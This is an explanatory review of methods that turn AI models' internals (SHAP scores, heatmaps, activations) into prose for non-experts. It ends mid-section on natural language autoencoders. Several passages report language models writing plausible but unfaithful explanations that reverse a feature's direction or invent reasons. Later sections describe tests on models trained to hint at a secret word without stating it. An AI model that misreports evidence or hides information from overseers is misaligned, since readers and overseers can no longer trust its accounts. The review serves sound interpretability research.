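# Do generated narrative explanations of AI models' internals help non-experts understand them?

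## What is being explained, to whom, and in what form

The AI models discussed here are mathematical functions that a computer has fitted to past examples. Such a model takes an input, such as the details of a loan application or the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability of default or the label "dog". Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain such outputs to people, usually with numbers and charts. In the last few years, researchers have begun using large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to turn those numbers into prose for readers with no technical training. Some of this prose is a story about how the original model reached its output. Researchers hope that people who could not read the chart will understand the model from the story, but this has to be tested.

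### What researchers can get out of a model

Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit the examples, but it doesn't produce a list of reasons that a person could look up. A random forest, a common choice for data in tables, combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests on the input. A neural network passes the input through layers of arithmetic. The list of numbers it holds at one layer while processing an input is called an activation. Anyone with access to the network can print an activation in full, but even specialists cannot interpret the unlabelled numbers, often thousands of them, just by reading them.

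Researchers therefore extract evidence in a form that is easier to understand. A feature attribution gives each input feature (an income, an age, a word in a sentence) a score for how far it moved the model's output and in which direction. For images and text, researchers often draw the scores on the input itself, as a heatmap over the picture or highlighting over the words. This is called a saliency map. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, produced counterfactuals for photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. They split each picture into segments, blurred a segment and ran the classifier again. If the label changed, that segment was the counterfactual.

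All of this is still hard to follow for a non-expert, meaning a reader without training in machine learning, who may know the subject of the prediction very well. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, have road-safety managers, clinicians and energy traders in mind. They describe engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. The people who must act on the prediction want to know why one variable counts for more than another, or what would happen to the prediction if they intervened, and they can't learn either from the list. Martens and colleagues also object to the length of such explanations, because the most popular attribution method scores every feature, and there may be dozens or hundreds. Engineers may not notice the problem.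 Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of over 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, argues that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what is useful to lay users.

### How SHAP scores add up

The method with the long lists is SHAP, which comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Its scores obey a simple sum:

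prediction = average output + the sum of the feature scores

In symbols, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M, where f is the model, x the input, and φ₁ to φ_M the scores of its M features. The starting value φ₀ is what one would predict knowing nothing about the case. It is typically the model's average output, though *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes that some analysts use the output for a chosen baseline input, such as an empty string when the model classifies text. Either way, each SHAP score is one feature's share of the difference between f(x) and φ₀.

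To get the scores, one reveals the features one at a time and records how the expected output changes. Take an invented credit model with two features and an average output of 0.30. Revealing the loan amount first raises the expected output to 0.45, and revealing the applicant's age then brings it down to 0.35. In the other order, age first lowers it to 0.25 and the loan amount then raises it to 0.35. The loan amount moved the output by +0.15 in one order and +0.10 in the other, so its SHAP score is the average, +0.125. Age gets −0.075. The two add up to +0.05, which is the distance from 0.30 to 0.35. With more features the same averaging runs over every possible order, and the general formula is

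φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and f(S) is the expected output when one knows only the features in S. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive scores have three properties at once: they sum to the prediction, they give nothing to a feature that is missing from the input, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so as to rely on it at least as much as before.

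A score is an average over all the orders in which the features could be revealed, so it does not indicate which feature the model used first, and there may be no such feature.

### One applicant, two texts

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) discusses the case of a loan applicant whom a random forest rated a good credit risk. The model's output measures the risk of bad credit, so a positive score counts against her.

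| Feature | Her value | SHAP score | Moves the output towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | 3,632 EUR | +0.13 | bad credit |
| Age | 22 | −0.12 | good credit |
| Housing | rents | −0.04 | good credit |
| Purpose | car | −0.03 | good credit |
| Sex | female | −0.03 | good credit |

The scores for these five features add up to 0.13 − 0.12 − 0.04 − 0.03 − 0.03 = −0.09, a net shift towards good credit. Calculating the prediction itself would also require the average output, which Cedro and Martens do not give, and the scores of any features left off the list.

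They then put the same five scores into words in two ways. The first text is a descriptive explanation, which lists the evidence without connecting it. It states the prediction, gives the credit amount as the most important feature with a contribution of +0.13 and age as the second most important with −0.12, and continues in the same pattern down to sex. The second is a narrative explanation, which connects the evidence into an ordered account of why the model gave its output. In this account, the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount", which pushes the decision towards bad credit. Her age then "acts as the strongest counterweight", her renting "further softens the initial financial concern", and the loan being for a car and her sex add smaller effects in the same direction. Together these four features outweigh the loan amount, so the model rates her a good risk.

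The narrative has one advantage over the descriptive text, which is that it connects each feature to an outcome the reader cares about. The numbers in the descriptive text are all correct, but the text doesn't explain that a plus sign means bad credit. Someone who reads that the model predicts good credit and that the loan amount contributed +0.13 could easily conclude that the large loan helped her, and would then get all five features backwards. The narrative omits the numbers, however, so the reader can't see that age nearly cancels the loan amount by itself.

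The story also adds a sequence that is not in the SHAP scores, in which the model starts with the loan amount and has an initial concern that her renting then softens. The ending is also uncertain, because without the missing average we can't tell whether the four favourable scores are the reason for the good rating, even though they outweigh the unfavourable one by 0.22 to 0.13. If the typical applicant is already well inside the good-credit range, the loan amount may never have threatened the rating, in which case the story's central reversal did not happen.

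One could write a narrative without these additions, but they come naturally with the form. Dahlstrom (2014), in *Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences*, gives a fairly standard definition of narrative as cause and effect among events that take place over time and affect particular characters. A list of SHAP scores has no time span or characters, so whoever turns it into a full story has to add them. The easiest way is to cast the model as a character who considers the features in turn. Cedro and Martens define narrative less strictly, by continuous structure, cause-effect mechanisms, fluency and varied vocabulary. They measure these properties with automatic metrics and don't test any readers. But their first rule for generating such texts is to have a clear arc with a beginning, middle and end, so something still has to come first.

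### Why expect a story to help?

Part of the case for narrative explanations rests on what people want when they ask why. On Miller's reading of the literature, they expect an explainer to select one or two causes of an event, and rarely want all of them. They find causes more satisfying than statistical relationships. They also treat an explanation as part of a conversation, so a good one takes account of what the listener already believes. A full table of SHAP scores meets none of these expectations. A short text about the main features and how they bear on the outcome at least resembles the explanations people give each other.

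Miller's other main finding is that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than something else they had expected. In his example, a system labels a picture as a spider and the user asks why it is not a beetle. The answer is that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six, with no need to mention eyes or wings. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), citing the philosopher Peter Lipton, note in *Explainable AI* that such a question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, since one only has to know where the two cases differ. This supports selective explanation more than storytelling. The narrative about the loan applicant is selective, but its scores compare the model's output for her with its average output, while a rejected applicant is more likely to compare herself with a neighbour who got the loan. A counterfactual explanation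 may serve her better, whatever its style.

The rest of the case comes from research on reading. Dahlstrom cites experiments in which people read narrative text twice as fast as expository text and recalled it twice as well, regardless of how familiar the topic was. Individual experiments disagree, and the best summary is a meta-analysis by Mar, Li and colleagues (2021), *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, which pooled 150 results from more than 33,000 participants. People remembered and understood stories better than expository texts by 0.55 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.79). The advantage was 0.48 for comprehension alone, and 0.44 for adults when memory and comprehension were combined.

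That is a respectable effect, but we shouldn't expect all of it to carry over to explanations of AI models. The results varied widely. About two thirds of the variation came from differences between studies, most of the rest from differences between results within the same study, and almost none from sampling error. Mar and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the results on memory, though not in those on comprehension. More importantly, most of the studies compared a story about one thing with an essay about another, whereas the two credit texts present the same five facts in different forms. In the eight studies that tried to match the content, the average advantage was about the same, at 0.57, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 1.27, so these studies cannot exclude an advantage of zero. The stories in this research also mostly had protagonists with goals and conflicts, which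 someone would have to invent for a paragraph about a credit score. Mar and colleagues warn against forcing all information into narrative form.

### Why it might mislead

Dahlstrom argues that readers judge a scientific claim by its accuracy but a narrative by whether its situations seem true to life. He describes narratives as intrinsically persuasive and hard to counter with facts. In *(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling*, Dahlstrom and Scheufele (2018) call storytelling a format that is "agnostic to truth", meaning that it works as well for someone with no evidence as for someone with plenty.

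Judging explanations by their plausibility is a problem because models often do things that people would not expect. The loan model counted being 22 in the applicant's favour, when most people would guess that it counted against her. An accurate account of that model sounds slightly implausible, so a reader who judges by plausibility will prefer a wrong one. The language model that writes the explanation might also produce a plausible but wrong account, because it learned from human text. If the explanation is meant to help people notice when a model behaves strangely, an ugly table is better than a narrative that smooths over the strange behaviour.

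### Three links between the model and the reader

A narrative can leave someone with a correct understanding of a model only if the evidence accurately reflects the model, the text accurately reflects the evidence, and the reader correctly understands the text. Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the next.

The evidence behind a narrative may itself be wrong about the model. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that the idea behind SHAP can be put into practice in several ways, which give very different results. Some assign scores to features that the model never uses. Suppose a model uses only income, and income differs between men and women in the data. Learning an applicant's sex then changes her expected income, and with it the model's expected output, so sex can receive a score even though it is not an input. A fluent narrative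 based on that score would include the claim that the applicant's sex affected the decision. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computed, and careful writing cannot make a narrative faithful if the evidence is not.

The text may then misreport the evidence, which is a failure of fidelity. Cedro and Martens print explanations that seven methods produced for the same applicant, from a list of scores in which loan duration replaces the car purpose. One method, a variant of the text generator Explingo, described her young age as raising her risk, although the score for age, −0.12, meant that it lowered her risk. XAIstories, which Martens and colleagues built, presented the size of the loan as a possible sign of "confidence in repayment ability", although loan size was the only feature on the list that counted against her. These are single texts about one applicant, too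 few to give an error rate. But both mistakes make a more natural story than the scores do, because people expect youth to worry a lender and expect the biggest factor behind a good rating to be favourable.

Finally, a reader can misunderstand an accurate explanation. The scores in the example explain one prediction for one person. According to Dahlstrom, people generalise from the particular case in a narrative, and a reader who does that here will conclude that the model favours young applicants, which nobody has shown. That reader has a wrong mental model (a working idea of how the system behaves) and will mispredict the system's output for the next 22-year-old. Researchers can catch this error by asking readers for such predictions, but not by asking whether the explanation was clear, since the same reader may sincerely answer yes. A quiz can also miss errors in the SHAP scores if its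 answer key comes from those scores, because a reader who has learned a faulty attribution gets full marks.

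## Generating text from feature scores and heatmaps

The safest way to put feature scores into words is to write the sentences in advance and have a program fill in the blanks. A template for the loan model might read "The [feature] of [value] [raised/lowered] the predicted risk". The program chooses the verb from the sign of the SHAP score. This prevents the error one language model made when it said the applicant's youth raised her risk, although the score was favourable.

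But text made from templates reads like a completed form. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, built templates for models that classify film reviews and news articles. Their program finds the highest-scoring words and short phrases and inserts them into hand-written sentences. The text matches the scores by design, but readers found it less helpful than a language model's version and wanted more varied sentences. A template also can't connect two features unless someone has written a sentence for that combination, and a model with thirty features has 435 pairs. Templates therefore mostly produce descriptive explanations, and researchers who want narratives use language models.

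### XAIstories: one prompt

Martens and colleagues generate each narrative with a single prompt to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. For data in tables, the prompt first describes the dataset, its features and the outcome that the model predicts. It then explains how SHAP works, names the predicted class and states whether the prediction was correct. Next, the researchers ask GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made this prediction. The story should cover only the features with the largest scores in either direction, take at most eight sentences and end with a summary. The prompt ends with a table of every feature's value and SHAP score.

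The stories are plausible. In one, a random forest predicted that a student would fail mathematics. The table gives the student's health as 1, and GPT-4 wrote that poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics". A SHAP score can show how far the health rating moved the prediction, but it contains no information about concentration. GPT-4 added that reason itself, and it is one a teacher might have given.

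In another story, a 27-year-old man rejected by the loan model lives in his own house, but the table lists him as renting. Martens and colleagues printed the first response they got each time instead of picking out the good ones. The method has no step for checking a story against its table before someone reads it.

For photographs, the prompt contains a counterfactual explanation instead of the scores. A template sentence gives the original class, the segment that changed the class when blurred, and the new class. A separate model names the segment. GPT-4 doesn't get the photograph, so the prompt also includes a detailed description of it from another tool.

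In one example, the classifier had labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and the label changed when the researchers blurred a cloud. The story generated from this counterfactual suggested that the cloud resembled the trail of a missile launch. Without the counterfactual, GPT-4 suggested that the lighthouse's long shape was to blame. The counterfactual helped the story identify a part of the picture that affected the label, but the trail is still a guess, because the blurring test shows that the cloud mattered but not why.

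### Explingo: a writer and a grader

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses a Narrator to write the text and a Grader to check it. Both are prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A program first sorts the features by the size of their SHAP scores, keeps the top few and writes each one as a name, a value and a contribution. The Narrator's prompt contains this list, a line explaining its format and a line on what the model being explained predicts, which gives the units of the contributions.

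In one example, a model predicts house prices. The input to the text generator lists a living area of 2,090 square feet with a contribution of 16,382.07, and a second floor of 983 square feet with a contribution of 16,216.99. The generated text states that the living space increases the predicted price by about $16,400 and that the second floor adds about $16,200.

To control the style, users write three to five sample narratives for the Narrator to imitate. Without samples, it produced phrases such as "increasing the price by 16382.07 units". In MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, Zytek explains that users find it easier to write an example of what they want than to define it, and that adding more style guidelines made errors more likely. The Narrator's accuracy also fell somewhat as the number of samples grew, so Zytek and colleagues had a program generate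 additional samples and keep only those that the Grader gave full or nearly full marks.

The Grader receives the SHAP scores and the finished text, and marks four properties:

| Property | What earns a high mark | Scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (A) | Every stated value, contribution and direction matches the scores | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Completeness (C) | All features appear, with their values and directions | 0 to 2 | 2 |
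| Fluency (F) | The style matches the user's samples | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Conciseness (S) | The text is short for its number of features | 0 to 4 | 1 |

GPT-4o gives each of the first three marks five times, and the system takes the average. Conciseness needs only a word count:

S = 4 × (2 − L / (n × L_max)), limited to the range from 0 to 4

where L is the number of words, n the number of features and L_max the longest acceptable number of words per feature. With four features and a limit of ten words each, a text of 40 words gets 4 points, one of 60 words gets 2, and one of 80 words gets none.

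The total grade is G = 4A + 2C + F + S, so each property can contribute up to 4 of the 16 points. If a text's grade falls below a chosen threshold, the system can withhold the text and show the user a graph of the scores.

Because the criteria are weighted equally, a text that gets the direction of a feature's contribution wrong but is complete, fluent and short still earns 12 points out of 16. A threshold on the total must therefore be above 12 to exclude inaccurate texts, unless users give accuracy more weight, as Zytek suggests for high-stakes cases. The accuracy score also measures only fidelity to the SHAP scores, because the Grader doesn't compare the text with the house-price model itself.

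Zytek defends having GPT-4o check its own work on the grounds that a language model often won't repeat a mistake when checking text instead of writing it. This is plausible for a reversed sign, which the Grader can look up. It is less convincing for mistakes that come from GPT-4o's general assumptions about what is likely, because the writer and the Grader share them.

### XstrAI: planning and revision

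Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, add a planning step and a way to correct faulty texts. Their system, XstrAI, explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. It works in four steps:

1. A program fills in an evidence card with the prediction, the feature values, the SHAP scores, the meaning of each feature and a list of claims that the text must not make. The evidence stays the same for all three audiences, and later steps can't change it.
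2. A planner, which is a language model, reads the card and decides on the order of the features, the tone and the necessary cautions. A plan for patients favours simple and unalarming language, while a plan for data scientists can keep rankings and magnitudes.
3. A writer receives the card and the plan and produces the text. The card limits what the text may contain, and the plan determines how to present it.
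4. A reviewer compares the text with both documents. It checks that the content comes from the card, that directions and relative sizes match the SHAP scores, that claims concern the model and not the patient's diagnosis, that there is no medical advice, and that the language suits the audience.

The reviewer scores the text from 1 to 5 and either accepts it or sends the work back to the planner, the writer or both, with a reason and instructions for the revision. Each case can go through at most two revisions, so it produces up to three texts. The planner and writer run on Alibaba's Qwen and the reviewer on Google's Gemma, because language models tend to rate text from their own model family more highly.

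Musicco and colleagues print the review of one text for a patient whom the model had classed as positive for stroke. The text listed all the most important features under a heading about why the model had given this answer. But two of them, hypertension and gender, had negative SHAP scores, meaning they had pushed the output away from a positive prediction. The reviewer gave the text 2 out of 5, left the plan unchanged, and returned the text to the writer with instructions to separate the features that counted towards the prediction from those that counted against it.

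The heading caused this error by turning a list of important features into a list of reasons. A check on the features' names and values would have missed it. The error could also have mattered to the patient, because we would expect a negative score for hypertension in someone with normal blood pressure. The text may therefore have partly attributed the result to a condition the patient didn't have.

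Musicco and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the reviewer at work, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer catches such errors. The process also stops after the second revision and outputs the text even if the reviewer still hasn't approved it.

### Highlighted words

The same methods work for a saliency map over a text. Feldhus and colleagues wrote each word of the input followed by its score in brackets, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)", and asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to explain the classifier's prediction. They told GPT-3.5 that the classifier had seen the words but not the scores. They also removed the predicted label from GPT-3.5's output to test whether readers could work out the prediction from the explanation.

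GPT-3.5 added associations and summaries that no template could supply, but it also misread the scores. For a news article that the classifier had labelled as business, it listed "group" and "growth" among the important words, although they had two of the lowest scores in the article. Most people would associate both words with business, so GPT-3.5 seems to have partly explained why a person would choose the label rather than why this classifier did.

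### Heatmaps over pictures

A highlighted part of a picture is more ambiguous than a highlighted word, because it shows where the evidence is without identifying it. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bird classifier whose heatmap covers the beak. The heatmap would look the same whether the classifier relied on the beak's shape, colour or texture.

To describe a heatmap, a language model needs information about what the bright regions show, and the easiest source is the picture itself. *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach. Its program draws a box around each bright region of the heatmap and records its position, relative size, three brightest parts and main colours. To name the object, the program sends the contents of the box to CLIP, a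 separate model that matches pictures with words. It puts all of this into a template to produce a caption, which the researchers then give to ChatGPT with a question about the classifier.

The object names therefore come from CLIP, not the classifier being examined. In one picture, CLIP named one of two identical objects "kite" and the other "bird". In another, it called a go-kart with its driver a "car". Readers of these captions might attribute CLIP's mistakes to the classifier. The researchers corrected both captions by hand before sending them to ChatGPT.

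ChatGPT's reports could also hide problems in the evidence. One prompt presented a heatmap as the classifier's evidence for "tiger cat", located on a cat, but included a caption that identified the object as a dog. The caption for a dog breed's heatmap identified the object as a cat. ChatGPT repeated the captions and concluded that the network could probably tell cats from dogs, without mentioning the contradictions.

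Newer systems use vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, so they don't need a caption first. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, black out the parts of the picture that the heatmap marks as unimportant. They multiply the brightness of each pixel by

M = 1 / (1 + exp(α × (β − v)))

where v is the pixel's value on the heatmap, from 0 to 1, β is the cut-off and α controls how sharp the edge is. With α = 25 and β = 0.4, a pixel with a value of 0.6 keeps 99% of its brightness, and one with a value of 0.2 keeps less than 1%. An earlier system, LangXAI, showed the vision-language model a coloured heatmap on top of the picture, but the colours can hide the object. When Nguyen and colleagues read the outputs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, they accepted 79% of its texts for blacked-out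 pictures and 54% for coloured ones.

The vision-language model receives the blacked-out picture and the classifier's label. It is instructed to say where the classifier's attention lies, whether this matches the object, and what "possible reasons" there are for the pattern, such as a similar shape or colour elsewhere. It also scores, from 0 to 5, how well the visible area covers the object.

Blacking out the background prevents the vision-language model from describing parts of the picture that the heatmap marks as unimportant. But the model still has to guess which property of the visible area the classifier used, and the request for possible reasons encourages this. The scoring gives full marks only if the heatmap covers the entire object, so a classifier that correctly recognises a bird from its beak alone would get a low score.

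### TextCAM: words from the network's own channels

Zhao and colleagues take the words from the network itself. Near its end, an image network has hundreds or thousands of channels, each of which responds to some pattern that the network learned in training. Channel j produces a grid of numbers, A_j, which shows how strongly its pattern appears at each place in the picture. A common type of heatmap, the class activation map, is a weighted sum of these grids:

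V = Σ w_j × A_j

where the weight w_j measures how much channel j counts towards the predicted class. The sum shows where the important channels were active, but it loses track of which channels they were.

TextCAM keeps the weights and replaces each grid with a description of what its channel responds to. To find this description, the researchers run the training pictures through the network and collect those to which the channel responds most strongly and most weakly. They then use CLIP, which represents both pictures and words as lists of numbers in a shared space. A standard statistical method finds the direction in that space, p_j, that best separates the two groups of pictures. If a channel responds to red things, its direction should point roughly towards the word "red". The directions are then added up in the same way as the grids:

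T = Σ w_j × a_j × p_j

where a_j is the channel's average response to the picture that needs explaining. In the last step, the method searches a fixed vocabulary for a few words that together come close to T, with a penalty for choosing near-synonyms.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on computer-generated pictures of coloured cubes and balls. They attached two classifiers to the same network, one for shape and one for colour. Given a picture of a blue cube, both classifiers produced nearly the same heatmap, centred on the cube, but TextCAM gave "cube" for the shape classifier and "blue" for the colour classifier. Someone captioning the heatmaps by looking at the picture would have had no way to tell which classifier was which.

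They also trained a shape classifier on pictures in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow, so that it could use colour as a shortcut. Then they switched off the 175 of its 2,048 channels that were most useful for telling colours apart. TextCAM's words shifted from colours towards shapes, while the heatmaps stayed in about the same place. Accuracy on pictures without the colour bias rose from 76% to 84%, so the network had been relying on colour.

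This is better evidence about the "what" than a caption, but it still depends on CLIP and on the vocabulary. The test with two classifiers offered only six words. ChatGPT drew up a much broader list for ordinary photographs, but a channel that responds to a pattern with no name will still get the nearest words available. A channel's direction may also pick up things that often appear alongside its pattern, such as water in pictures of wading birds. TextCAM produces a few words, such as "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" for an egret, so a language model that turned them into a narrative could add things just as one that starts from SHAP scores could.

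### What to leave out and what to add

Every system has to decide which features to mention. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, a co-author of Explingo, told MIT News that natural language frees researchers from choosing which features to show on a chart. But somebody still has to decide how many features the Narrator receives. Feldhus and colleagues offer a way to measure what such a choice omits, which they call coverage:

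coverage = sum of the sizes of the mentioned scores / sum of the sizes of all scores

For the loan applicant's five scores, a text about only the loan amount and her age would have a coverage of 0.25 / 0.35, or 71%. But those two scores add up to +0.01, a slight push towards bad credit, while all five add up to −0.09, a push towards good credit. Keeping only the largest scores can therefore reverse the overall direction and give the reader an explanation that doesn't fit the prediction.

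XstrAI also changes the order of the features. Its texts for patients leave out the raw values and move features that a person can act on, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.62 places, while features such as age move down by 0.31. This may be more useful to a patient, but a reader who assumes the first feature is the most important will sometimes be wrong.

Causal language is harder to control, since it is difficult to explain anything without the word "because". In one sample narrative for Explingo, a house's small living space "reduces its predicted price by about $12,000". Another reads "This house is cheaper because it has less above ground living space". A SHAP score supports the first sentence, which is about a prediction, but not the second, which is about the house's actual price. An owner who reads the second might conclude that an extension would pay for itself. A third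 sample, about a pupil, includes the claim that male students tend to fail more often, which no explanation of a single prediction can establish. The Narrator imitates its samples, so it can make similar unsupported claims. XstrAI's card forbids causal claims, but putting body mass index first in a text for patients may still suggest that losing weight would change the result.

The remaining choice is how much background knowledge to add, and some is necessary. Explingo's language models can't determine from size alone whether a file or a house is "larger" than usual, so Zytek and colleagues suggest giving them the average value of each feature. Anyone can check such a comparison against the data.

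They would also like future versions to rationalise the model's behaviour. If a house gets a higher predicted price because it dates from 1930, the text might add that older houses in this market sell for more because of their better materials and their history. Five of the data scientists in Martens and colleagues' surveys objected to such additions, and one described them as "postulating beyond the facts". The explanation about materials may be true of the housing market, but the model could have learned to favour 1930 from a data-entry error. The SHAP score would be the same in that case, and a language model could still write the same explanation.

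## Generating text from activations

Feature scores only relate a model's inputs to its output. To find out what happens in between, researchers look at the activations. Most of this work is on language models, partly because they already contain a step that converts activations into words.

### Reading a middle layer as words

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At every layer it holds a separate activation for each token in the text. After the last layer, it compares the activation with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the tokens that match best get the highest probabilities. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied this last step to the layers in the middle. This is the logit lens:

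probabilities = softmax(W × N(h))

Here h is the activation from a middle layer, N rescales it as the model would before its final step, and each row of W is one token's stored list of numbers. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The method produces a ranked list of tokens for any layer and requires no training.

The list can mislead if a middle layer stores information in a different format from the last layer. A newer version, J-lens, therefore first multiplies h by a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer affects the last layer on average.

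Both methods produce only single tokens. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B an unfinished sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the obvious intermediate step is to identify the object as a black hole. J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token could also begin other phrases, such as "black coffee". Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, shows the model the original sentence and has it complete such fragments into phrases, then ranks the phrases by how well they match the activation. It ranked "black hole" first.

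In a test on 2,400 similar prompts with five models, the right phrase reached the top ten in 37% of cases when Concept Lens started from J-lens, and in 55% when it started from another lens. With an older method that uses a fixed list of phrases, the rate was 22%. A case counted as a success if the right phrase reached the top ten at any of several middle layers, so someone who doesn't already know the answer would have to pick it out from many wrong phrases.

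Still, the method can find information that the model's output omits. Gong and colleagues gave a model two similar puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, but for the contradictory puzzle Concept Lens also produced "contradiction between the statements".

### Labels for neurons and features

Another approach is to label the parts of an activation. The simplest part is a neuron, which contributes a single number. Researchers run the network on a large collection of text, gather the passages where that number is highest, and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common.

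Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often label features instead. A feature here is a pattern across the whole activation, not an input such as income. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder learns a large set of these patterns and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. One public set for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times as many as there are numbers in the activation.

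*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose a label for a feature automatically. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", one candidate label is "city names". A second language model, the simulator, predicts how strongly the feature would respond to each token in new text if that label were right. The method selects the label whose predicted responses correlate most closely with the actual ones.

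The average correlation for the public labels of Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.43, though simulator error may explain some of the shortfall. Labels also describe what activates a feature but not what the model then does with it. A list of all the active features' labels is a descriptive explanation, and the reader has to work out how the features connect.

### Asking questions about an activation

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed a more direct method in 2024, which they called LatentQA. They trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to more kinds of question. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with additional training. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and a program adds one collected activation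 to each placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

where h is the placeholder's own activation after the second layer, v is the collected activation, and the bars denote length. The formula makes the added part as long as h, whatever the original size of v. The oracle doesn't receive the text that the activation came from, but it can learn to infer some of that text.

Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds:

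| Source of the activations | Example of a question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the assistant has a special instruction, such as to act like a pirate | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction |
| Seven classification datasets | "Is this sentiment positive?" | The dataset's labels |
| Ordinary text and chats | Which tokens come before or after this? | The text |

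Users can then ask any question, including ones unlike those in training. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues applied the oracle to models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, where the secret was an encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. But in one of the three secret-keeping tests, researchers did better than the oracle by using only the model's text, for example by having it complete "The secret is...".

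The answers are often vague or invented. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly blame the LatentQA questions, which often ask for details that are hard to recover from an activation and so may teach the oracle to guess. An oracle can also reconstruct the original text and answer from that, in which case the user could read the text instead. Bauer and colleagues therefore had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer by reading only the first. With these questions and some technical changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but they report that it still hallucinates frequently.

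They also found that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions. On a task about detecting flattery, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But in random pairs of one flattering and one non-flattering case, its probabilities favored "Yes" over "No" more strongly for the flattering case 83% of the time. A researcher can inspect those probabilities, but someone who reads only the answer learns nothing about whether a case involves flattery.

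Repeating the question and keeping only consistent answers improves accuracy. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only answers that at least eight samples agreed on, 94% of the kept answers were right, but only 19% of cases had such an answer.

### Training models to describe their own computations

Li and colleagues, who first released their paper in November 2025, took their training answers from experiments on the model itself. They trained explainers to answer three types of question:

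1. Which inputs activate this feature? The correct answer is the feature's label.
2. What happens to the output if we replace part of the model's activations? For example, one can run the model on "Paris is the capital of" but insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of".
3. What happens to the answer if we remove part of the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is B?

The explainer learns to predict the results of the experiments without rerunning them. An answer to the third question is a counterfactual explanation in words, and is probably the easiest of the three kinds of answer for a non-expert to use.

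Li and colleagues tested whether a model explains itself better than another model can. On new features of Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy of Llama scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the reference labels. Qwen3-8B scored 70, and copying the label of the most similar known feature scored 59. The gap between Llama and Qwen was wider for complete activations, which none of the explainers had seen in training. The simulator's correlation was 0.50 for the Llama copy and 0.21 for Qwen.

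The copy's advantage may come mostly from storing information in a similar way to Llama-3.1-8B, rather than from self-knowledge. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features about as well as the copy did, with scores of 77. A much larger Llama model's score rose from 64 to 74 after Li and colleagues taught it to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format.

### Natural language autoencoders

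Nobody can write the correct description of an arbitrary activation, so the methods above train on cases where researchers can get the answer from another source. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. They developed the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

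A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor receives only z, and produces ĥ, its estimate of h.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of |h − ĥ|²

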